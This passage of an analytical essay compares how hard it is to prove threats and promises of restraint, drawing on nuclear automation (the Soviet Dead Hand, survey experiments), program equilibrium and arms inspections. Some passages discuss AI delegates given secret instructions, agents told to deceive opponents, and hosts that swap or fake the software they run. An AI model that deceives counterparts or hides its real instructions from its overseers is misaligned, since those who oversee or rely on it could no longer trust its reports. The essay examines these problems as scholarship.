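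Every threat needs an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies, but what a state does to make its threat more credible can make that assurance less credible. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly argues that targets often defy threats they believe because they expect to suffer either way. Low success rates don't prove this by themselves, since states may save their threats for stubborn opponents. Pauly supports the claim with records of how four governments responded to pressure over their nuclear programmes.

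Some targets suspect that the demand is a pretext for an attack. Pauly's more original point is that a sincere state may also punish a target that complied. The state may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. It may have recruited allies or legislators who want more than it does and can punish the target themselves. Or the target's concession may reveal something that makes the state angrier. In 2023, Iran released five American prisoners in exchange for access to $6 billion of its own money, which went to an account in Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

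An assurance does not have to be perfect. Pauly describes compliance as a gamble in which targets accept a greater risk of being punished anyway if the punishment for defiance is more severe. Suppose a target loses 20 by giving in and 100 by being punished. If the target is certain that defiance will bring punishment, it does better to give in as long as the chance of being punished anyway is below 80 per cent. If it thinks defiance has only a 50 per cent chance of bringing punishment, that limit falls to 30 per cent.

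A stronger threat can make up for a weaker assurance, but only up to a point. If a military build-up raises the threat's credibility from 50 to 100 per cent, but also raises the fear of being attacked anyway from 20 to 90 per cent, a target that would have given in before the build-up will now resist.

### When threats and assurances support each other

The trade-off is not inevitable. Pauly's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, argues that the credibility of threats and the credibility of assurances can vary independently, and that coercion works best when both are credible. The later book puts more weight on the dilemma, but still recommends ways to reassure a target without weakening the threat, such as attaching a separate punishment to each demand. In the survey on China, a record of restraint also made the assurance more believable without making the threat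 less so.

In Kydd and McManus's model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a better one. Assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them, either because power is shifting or because neither side values a compromise enough. The difficulty of proving restraint may therefore hardly matter in an ordinary quarrel over a border or a tariff. But a rival that expects to fall permanently behind in AI faces the kind of shift in power that makes assurances necessary.

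Researchers also disagree about audience costs. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. But in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), which Patell and Guest cite, Takei concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Cebul and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues (2015), who found that leaders face audience costs when they enter a conflict after publicly promising to stay out. These findings may be compatible. Yoder explains his finding by noting that voters at home are often hawkish, whereas the title of Takei's paper refers to a country's reputation abroad. If audiences do punish broken assurances, tying hands is more useful for reassurance than Yoder suggests. The punishment would still have to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, which is much easier to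 arrange when the gain is a disputed island than when it is world domination.

### What a machine changes

A machine running a fixed rule could remove several of these doubts. An aggressive new president cannot change the rule by persuasion, and it stays the same however powerful the machine's owner becomes. If the owner publishes the trigger, the rival knows which issue the commitment covers.

A retaliation machine might even ease the assurance dilemma. Pauly suggests that the most reassuring threat is one that loses force when the target complies. In 2016, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan threatened to put Syrian refugees on buses to Europe unless the European Union gave Turkey more help. Once European money was paying to house the refugees in Turkey, the threat lost much of its force. Similarly, a machine that can fire only when a rival crosses a line would be harmless to a rival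 that does not cross it.

The machine would have to recognise compliance in time. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam. The city surrendered, but the order to call off the raid reached the air base late, and the bombers destroyed much of the city.

The machine's reliability helps predict its owner's conduct only if the owner cannot override or bypass it. A retaliation machine meets this condition if its owner cannot stop it, but the owner of a restraint machine could still use another weapon. If a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the owner will turn aggressive, and an 80 per cent chance that an aggressive owner would find another weapon, the rival still faces a 24 per cent risk despite the machine.

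Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about weapons built to fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up a large enough part of the American arsenal, and rivals would need a way to check that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements.

A state that intends to retaliate loses little by automating its threat, apart from the machine's price and the risk of a false alarm. A state that intends to hold back loses more by automating its restraint, because it gives up options it might need against a third country. It may therefore prefer a weaker restriction, which a dishonest state could copy without losing too much.

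An aggressive state with another weapon in reserve loses even less from the lock, because it can still attack. For that state, the lock is only an unrecoverable expense, which it will accept as readily as a restrained state would.

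## The view that automated threats are just as hard to prove

Sceptics of the argument from logic reply that showing a rival one working machine is not enough to prove a threat. A missile on display proves that a state can punish, but an automated threat also includes the claim that nobody will stop the machine after the rival has crossed the line. On this view, the owner of a retaliation machine has to prove a negative, just as the owner of a restraint machine does.

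### Proving that nobody can stop the machine

The earlier formula for a threat was ∃s P(s), meaning that at least one system will punish a rival that crosses the line. This requires both a system that can punish and an owner who cannot stop it. Let s stand for any system that has the sensors, rule and weapons to punish, and let O(o, s) mean that the owner could use override o to stop s. The automated threat is then ∃s ¬∃o O(o, s), meaning that at least one such system has no override.

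A promise of restraint contains a similar negative claim, because a lock on a missile force does little to restrain an owner who can open it. Let s now stand for any system able to attack, and let U(u, s) mean that u is a way for the owner to attack with s. The promise is ∀s ¬∃u U(u, s), meaning that the owner has no way to attack with any system.

The sceptics are right that both commitments contain a negative claim, but the threat requires that claim to be true of only one system, while the promise requires it to be true of all of them. Suppose a state has ten systems, each with five places where the owner could interfere. To prove the threat, inspectors have to rule out interference at five places, and the state can offer them whichever system is easiest to check. To prove restraint, they have to rule it out at all fifty places and then show that there is no eleventh system.

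That comparison slightly understates how hard it is to prove a threat, because an override need not be part of the machine it stops. The owner could cut the power, feed the sensors false readings, jam the launch signal or blow up the missiles. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the US Department of Defense, includes a conversation with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. He said that Soviet troops kept explosives on hand to destroy their own silos if an enemy was about to overrun them. Inspecting a launch computer would not have revealed those explosives. If the owner might also have a secret jammer somewhere in the country, looking for an override starts to resemble looking for a hidden weapon.

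A demonstration would not prove that the owner of an automated threat is unable to stop it. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, suggest demonstrations as a way for a state to make its claim of automation more believable, but a test only shows that the machine fires when its owner wants it to. If the rival asked the owner to try to stop the machine, an owner with a hidden override would pretend to fail, just as the owner of a restraint machine could pretend to be unable to open the lock.

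Modern AI may add another way for the threat to fail. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to make threats more credible because computers don't weigh the consequences of a nuclear launch unless someone has programmed them to. That would be true of a simple rule, but a model trained on large amounts of data might have picked up a tendency to refuse. Because its decisions are hard to explain, neither the owner nor the rival could easily rule this out.

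### The Soviet Dead Hand

The most famous automated threat is the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built it to go off if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. Dr. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is convincing because its decision process "rules out human meddling". He then complains that the Soviets have defeated its purpose by keeping it secret. The Soviets never have to prove this threat, because the Americans take the Soviet ambassador's word that the machine exists and that nobody can stop it.

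The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it to the American public in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). According to Blair, the General Staff, the country's highest military body, would turn the system on in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station. Equipment there would look for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If it detected both, it would assemble a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for half an hour, signaling the missiles to fire.

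Blair believed that the station needed only a small team to carry out some mechanical procedures, and that everything else was automatic. In other accounts, a person made the final decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors that also checked the link to the leadership. If the link was dead, they write, the system would give a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker the power to launch. The journalist David Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writes that Soviet leaders reconsidered a fully automatic design and left the decision to three duty officers in a bunker deep underground.

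Even people who worked on Soviet missile systems disagreed about whether an automatic trigger existed. In December 1992, General Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off the automatic system without anyone having to push a button, although it was off except in a crisis. Nine months later, the missile designer Viktor Surikov told one of the same interviewers that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it. Hines and colleagues record that Surikov said Akhromeev had done so on Korobushin's advice.

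A more recent history, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), supports Surikov on the main point. The nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig explains that a reserve command post could order a launch only if the leadership had authorised it in advance and the post had confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode, so someone would still have had to assess the situation. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

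This history is good evidence for the sceptics. Even researchers who have interviewed the system's designers and read Soviet documents cannot say exactly what the people in the bunker could decide for themselves, and an American president in the 1980s would have known far less.

The Dead Hand also had a built-in override, since a working link to the General Staff was enough to keep it from acting. As long as the leaders survived, retaliation was therefore up to them. Podvig notes that they might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single explosion, if they took it for an accident. The system did not make retaliation against a limited attack more certain. It supported the narrower threat that killing the leaders would not prevent a response.

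A rival has good reason to expect an override in any such machine, because the owner needs protection against mistakes. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A government that takes such care to prevent accidents will struggle to convince anyone that it has built a machine it cannot stop.

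### A deterrent that nobody knew about

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later learned that the Soviets were testing the Dead Hand, and that one missile was a command rocket that had ordered the other to launch. American observers had watched the whole system work without recognising the threat, because they couldn't see the rule that had triggered the launches.

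A secret machine can deter a rival that suspects it exists, but this one seems to have aroused little suspicion. Colonel Valery Yarynich helped to perfect the system before it went on duty in 1985. Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich came to call the secrecy "utter stupidity", because the system could deter only an adversary who knew about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a joke in Kubrick's film about the same problem.

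Some Soviet officials had seen the problem. Podvig describes a 1980s proposal to switch the system to automatic mode during high tension and notify the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. It did not win enough support.

It is hard to know whether the Americans would have believed such a notice. Podvig says the Soviets never tried to explain their command procedures to the Americans, and thinks the explanation might have failed anyway. The Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism. The Americans thought the new Soviet missiles were for a first strike, although Podvig argues that the Soviets had neither the ability nor a plan to launch one against American strategic forces.

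A notice about the Dead Hand would have met the same distrust, but it could have worked despite more of it. Its purpose was to deter an American president from trying to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack. Even a president who thought the notice was probably a bluff would have had to consider what would happen to American cities if it was true. But if he thought the no-first-use promise was probably false, he would have gone on preparing for a Soviet attack.

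### An experiment that assumes the proof

Nobody has used an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested one in three survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030 after the war in Ukraine has ended, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

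Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz later dropped the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real system might well have an override.

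| Survey | Respondents | Wording on final decision | Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | Included | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 UK citizens | Removed | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | Removed | None (about 39% either way) | About 9 points lower |

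Each member of the public read only one of the two explicit threats. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of the people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. The 2024 survey dropped the wording on the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable to the public, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer clear. Comparing the two surveys is the closest they come to testing doubts about an override, but the test is loose because the 2024 respondents still read that the response would be completely automated, and the two surveys used different people.

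The instructions given to respondents are the main limitation of the experiment as a study of proof. Schwartz and Horowitz told everyone who read an explicit threat that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. People who read the automated version also learned that the agencies had confirmed the launch system was on, so they never had to wonder whether Putin was bluffing about the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz did this deliberately to compare strong versions of both threats, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to later research.

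The experiment shows what an automated threat might achieve once the other side believes in the machine, but not how hard it is to create that belief. No respondent read about an automated promise of restraint, so the surveys do not directly compare the two kinds of commitment.

An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), contains a hint that the confirmation mattered. Everyone in the 2023 survey first read a warning that did not explicitly threaten nuclear use and came with no confirmation from the intelligence agencies. At that point 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After they read one of the explicit threats, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The agencies' confirmation and Putin's blunter language may both have contributed to the change, but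 the survey design cannot separate their effects.

Automation also made the public more afraid of an accident. In 2023 it added just over 13 points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. That weakens the threat's assurance that staying back is safe, because on average automation raised the perceived danger of staying back by about as much as the perceived danger of crossing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still encourage people to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the machine off, but not if the machine would stay on anyway.

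### Bluffing about automation

Schwartz and Horowitz took up the missing question of proof in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article published in *War on the Rocks* in August 2026. They concede that verifying that a state had automated its nuclear launch would be extremely hard. The state would be unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so a rival will doubt the claim from the start. And if automation makes threats more effective, a state has an incentive to claim falsely that it has automated its weapons, since it could gain the advantage without risking an accidental launch.

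Sharing the code would solve only part of the problem, because an inspector could learn from it what the software will do with a signal but not whether the signal will arrive. The rival would also need to know that the same code was running on the real machine and that nobody could cut a cable between the computer and the missiles.

Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could still make a claim of automation more believable. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A government that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to try it, and an autocrat who is known to distrust the army may seem more willing to hand its job to a machine. Leaders who announce such a system in public risk their reputations, since being caught bluffing will make them harder to believe next time. Spies or intercepted messages may also reveal whether the claim is true.

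Most of this evidence concerns whether the machine exists, not whether its owner can stop it. An autocrat who distrusts his officers has reason to replace them with a computer, but also to keep an off switch for himself. A spy who has seen the machine can report that it is real, but would have to know about every arrangement the leader has made to report that there is no switch. The risk to a leader's reputation is also weak, because a hidden override may never be discovered unless a rival crosses the line and the machine fails to fire.

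A state can bluff by claiming to have a machine it has not built, or by building one and claiming that nobody can stop it. The first bluff is risky because the state has nothing to show if its rival demands a demonstration. Hiding an override is safer because the machine will pass any test its owner wants it to pass.

Deception about restraint is nearly always the safer kind, because a state can show inspectors a real lock on a real missile force while hiding a key or another weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz are just as pessimistic about verifying a treaty against automated launch, which they say might be impossible.

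### When a doubtful threat is enough

Defenders of the asymmetry can accept all these doubts and still argue that a threat needs less proof. Schwartz and Horowitz say that a claim of automation can work even if the rival isn't certain it is true, and that a reasonable chance might be enough to make the rival consider backing down.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state's leaders would order retaliation themselves. The state then announces a retaliation machine. The rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine exists and is on, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody would stop it if it does. The machine therefore adds a 15 per cent chance of punishment. In the other 70 per cent of cases the leaders decide for themselves, which adds 3.5 per cent. The announcement has raised the total chance of punishment from 5 to 18.5 per cent. If the rival would gain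 10 by crossing the line and lose 100 if punished, a chance of punishment above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. It now stays back, even though it thinks the machine is probably a bluff.

Now suppose the state announces a restraint machine, and the rival has the same doubts. It sees a 30 per cent chance that the lock is real and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that the owner has no way round it. The chance that the machine rules out an attack is therefore 15 per cent. If the rival had previously put the danger of an attack at 20 per cent, it now lowers that to 17 per cent. A rival that would lose 100 in an attack and could protect itself for 5 will still pay for protection.

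In this example, the possibility of an override weakens the evidence for both machines equally, but the threat still works and the promise doesn't, because the promise requires more confidence from the other side. The same threat would not deter a rival that stood to gain 20 by crossing the line.

The MPs' answers show how automating a threat might influence people without making it more believable to them. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine points less willing to defy the automated one. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in fifty such surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with Putin.

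An MP who is confident that the chance is 39 per cent has the same average estimate as one who thinks 8 and 70 per cent are equally likely. If they cared only about average losses, they would make the same choice. The explanation therefore works only if some MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake or give extra weight to the worst case. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The survey did not test either idea.

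If a dislike of unknown odds is responsible, it gives threats another advantage over promises. A rival that has no idea whether a retaliation machine would fire has a reason to stay back, so the machine's owner can leave some of the rival's questions unanswered. Schwartz and Horowitz even mention deliberate ambiguity as an option, similar to Washington's refusal to say exactly what it would do to defend Taiwan. But the same uncertainty about whether a restraint machine would work gives the rival a reason to arm itself.

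The MPs' answers also count against the claim that automation makes threats more credible. They were the people closest to real decisions, and intelligence agencies had supposedly confirmed that the machine was on, but the MPs did not think Russia was any more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this limits the incentive to automate, and they call the effects they found meaningful but modest.

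A modest chance of punishment is also much less useful against a target that would lose a lot by giving in. In the 2023 survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing Putin's line after reading an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's duty to defend a NATO ally and partly to some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

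They also cite the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Pakistan had not automated its threat, so we can't tell from this case what difference automation would have made. It does show that a country defending territory it considers its own may accept some risk of nuclear war.

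The override problem becomes serious against such a target. A rival that has to be 60 per cent sure of punishment to be deterred, like the one in the earlier table, will cross if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that someone will stop the machine, even if it knows the machine is on. The owner would then need to provide good evidence that there is no override, and the Soviet case suggests this is hard.

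Schwartz and Horowitz expect claims of automation to be less credible when the state making them has little at stake. A small chance of punishment can deter a rival with little to gain, but that rival may not believe that anyone would risk an accidental nuclear war over a minor dispute. An automated threat is therefore most useful to a state that cares a great deal about an issue and faces a rival that cares much less. A state protecting itself from a surprise attack on its leaders, as the Soviet Union was, may be in that position, but a state trying to take a neighbour's land usually is not.

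## The view that promises are easier because the other side will help to check them

Proving a commitment often takes work from both sides, and a rival can refuse to help, though both the sceptics and their critics assume it will study whatever evidence it can get. Leskelä argues that the need for help makes promises easier to prove than threats, because a rival has good reason to help confirm a promise and little reason to help someone threaten it.

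### Why a target might refuse to look

Leskelä gives the example of a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that binds him to kill his hostages unless his demands are met. People designed contracts and courts to support agreements that both parties want, so a threatener cannot use them.

Advanced AI systems may have the same difficulty. Leskelä expects them to be about as hard to read from outside as brains are, and notes that researchers still cannot explain most of what a roundworm with 302 neurons does, even with a map of its connections. To predict an AI system's behavior, outsiders might have to study its design, training and history. AI systems could pool resources to build a much more powerful arbitrator that would examine them and vouch for their commitments. Those that expected to gain from reliable promises would contribute, and they could forbid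 the arbitrator from helping with extortion.

The recipient of a promise would help to check it because confirming the promise could save money on protection. Suppose a rival pays 5 to protect itself from a state that has promised restraint, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the promise is sound. A perfect inspection would let the rival stop paying in 80 per cent of cases, so the inspection is worth up to 4.

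Suppose a state is considering a machine that would retaliate if the rival crossed a line. The rival would gain 10 by crossing and lose 100 if punished. If the state expects the rival to examine the machine, the state builds it, and the rival stays back and gains nothing. If the state knows the rival will never look, it has no reason to build the machine, so the rival crosses and gains 10. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) similarly observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that players may want a reputation for resisting coercion, but also one for accepting changes that benefit everyone.

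Refusing to look helps the rival only if it stops the state from building the machine. If the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a working machine already exists, it would lose 20 on average by crossing, so it stays back. With a perfect inspection it would gain 7 on average, because 70 per cent of the time it would find no working machine and could cross safely. It would therefore want to look, in the hope of exposing a bluff. Leskelä concedes in a footnote that a threatener could commit itself whether or not the target listens, but considers this unwise.

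### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have modelled what mutual checking could achieve if it worked perfectly. Each player writes a computer program to choose a move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Howard introduced the idea in 1988, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). The standard version comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004).

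The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives your payoff first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

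Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and both players get 3. If you submit anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, which leaves you with at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

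Matching texts is a crude test, because one extra space would make the programs defect. A reader that understood code could accept any program that would cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best of these models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, even without the comments and descriptive class names that might have given the answer away. Newer models would probably do better.

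In another experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This is encouraging for mutual checking, although the programs were short scripts, which are far easier to read than a neural network.

Readable programs can support threats as well as promises. Even the program that cooperates with its copy includes a threat to defect against everything else. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, both players could submit a program under which you always cooperate and the other player cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. You would get 1.2 on average and the other player 4.2. You would still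 accept this, because submitting any other program would leave you with at most 1. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the general point that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

The model cannot settle whether targets would refuse to look, because every program receives the other's text automatically.

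### The program on show and the program that acts

In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs exactly the programs that the players submitted, and nothing else acts for them. States have no such computer, so a state could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one, or run the peaceful program while another system attacks.

Checking which program is running is difficult even on a declared machine. *VET Your Agent* (2025) explains that most methods of authenticating software rely on the host, the machine running the program, to report accurately. A malicious host can swap the program, tamper with its inputs or forge its outputs. Better methods might solve this problem, but they would not reveal a hidden machine.

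Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma the other player submits an exact copy of your program, but may also have a hidden system that will defect on its behalf. Your program detects the copy and cooperates, which gets you 3 if there is no hidden system and 0 if there is one. Defecting would have got you a safe 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden system is below two in three. If a hidden system would leave you with −100 instead of 0, that chance has to be below 2 per cent. Mutual checking can therefore support an ordinary trade despite serious doubts, but it can support a promise not to launch a devastating attack only when there is very little doubt.

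### Delegates whose instructions nobody can see

Hopes for AI negotiators face the same problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to raise an army. If both commissions send armies to claim it, the countries fight a devastating war.

The governments cannot predict what their commissions will decide, but they can make war impossible. Each tells its commission that, if the other government gives the same instructions, it must not raise an army and must treat a clash between unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a dispute with the same structure as before, so they should claim the desert in the same circumstances. But if both claim it, the result is a harmless stand-off.

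This works because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and that the commissions must follow them. A government that secretly told its commission to raise an army could seize the desert from an unarmed neighbour. As Leskelä points out, a delegate's instructions must be credible before they can make anything else credible, and an AI delegate as complex as its owner may be no easier to read. One remedy would be to train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But a more capable system would probably have to carry out the agreement, and the other side would have to trust that system too.

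In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study promises that outsiders can check afterwards by watching what the players did, without anyone having to see inside a delegate. One kind is "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who could hide loopholes in a contract with Bob, so Bob insists on a simple contract that is worse for both of them. If Alice promises their friends that she will leave out the loopholes, and would be ashamed to break her word, Bob can accept a more flexible contract.

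A promise never to strike first is also easy to check afterwards, since everyone would notice the attack. But the penalty comes after the breach, and a successful first strike might leave nobody able to impose it. Promises that rely on later penalties are better suited to smaller matters, where the victim and the courts will survive a breach.

### Threats that a target cannot ignore

Leskelä's argument is strongest when the target can't see a threat without helping to check it. Nobody can tell by looking at a data centre whether the AI model inside would retaliate against an attack. The owner might have to invite the target to test the model, and the target could decline. American intelligence failed to recognise even the Dead Hand, a much simpler machine, when it tracked the system's test in 1984.

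But Leskelä makes an exception for "dumber mechanisms", which suit destructive threats. This exception matters because a state that wants to deter an attack can use a simple machine. It can announce the trigger, parade the missiles and test them in the open. Seismometers in other countries detect a large nuclear explosion even if their governments would rather not know about it. A public test cannot rule out a hidden override, but a threat may work without that much proof.

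Governments also spy on their rivals for their own protection, and they can hardly stop just to avoid learning about threats. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a British official who wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear "from one source or another" if another country was building a battleship or submarine. A state that wants its threat to be believed only has to let the spies see it. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a newly armed state will want to reveal its strength, because this improves its bargaining position. They also cite research showing that the threatening state may itself prevent the proof by hiding its strength, if revealing it would help an enemy prepare countermeasures.

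### When the state making the promise cannot afford to be seen

The recipient of a promise may be eager to inspect, but the state that made the promise may be afraid to allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. A treaty can work only if monitoring is good enough to make cheating unprofitable but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or start its own arms race than keep the treaty.

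Leaving out a small adjustment for the value of future payoffs, cheating is unprofitable when

[s + p(1 − s)]R ≥ sG − k

Here, s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and p is the chance that monitors detect an effort that fails. R is the reward for compliance that the cheat would lose, G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses R if it succeeds, because everyone then learns about the new weapons, or if it fails and is detected.

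Suppose s is 10 per cent, R is 20, k is 2 and G is 130. Monitors then need at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the effort. If G rises to 210, they need about 94 per cent. Now suppose that inspections good enough to detect more than 70 per cent of efforts would also reveal how to destroy the state's defences. The countries can agree on a treaty with a detection rate between 50 and 70 per cent if G is 130, but no level of inspection is acceptable to both if G is 210.

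Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some level of inspection would always make a treaty possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This supports part of Leskelä's argument, since both sides would then gladly cooperate in checking a promise. The trade-off is mildest when inspectors can check a few large sites that hold no other secrets. It is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or easily mistaken for civilian technology, because inspectors have to visit more places and look more closely.

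Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could check compliance. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown whether a country was preparing to do so.

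Britain resisted those inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany, so inspections meant to prove Britain's restraint would have made its threat to fight Germany less credible.

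The trade-off also shaped Cold War treaties. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded because by then satellites could count missiles in fixed silos without inspectors. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to track. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals' objections to inspections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country.

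Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but three settings are too few to establish how often it is the main obstacle to arms control. The Soviet change of mind also suggests that governments sometimes overestimate the danger of being seen.

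Proving a promise usually exposes more secrets than proving a threat. A state can open just the missile base with the fewest secrets to prove that it is able to retaliate, but it has to open every base to prove that none is preparing an attack. A rival's eagerness to help check does not make opening the bases safer, because a rival looking for targets would be just as eager.

One solution is to have a third party inspect the state and report only whether it has kept its promise. Leskelä's arbitrator would be a version of such an inspector. Coe and Vaynman warn that each state would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out.

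Software might eventually do part of this job. Current methods can prove to outsiders that a secret program with a particular digital fingerprint is running, but not what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an automated check of the source code inside a protected part of a processor, which would tie the result to the fingerprint without disclosing the code. The prototype scans a Python script for security flaws, a much easier task than showing that a military system will never attack. If the method worked for such systems, and the rival trusted the processor, a state could prove what its declared software does without revealing the code to its enemies.

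## What arms inspections show about proving absence

Governments have tried for decades to prove that they do not have certain weapons. Iraq, South Africa, Iran and Syria have all told inspectors that they had no forbidden weapons, or none left. When such a claim fails to convince, the state may lack good evidence, or its rivals may be unwilling to act on good evidence, and both happened in Iraq.

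### Iraq destroyed the evidence with the weapons

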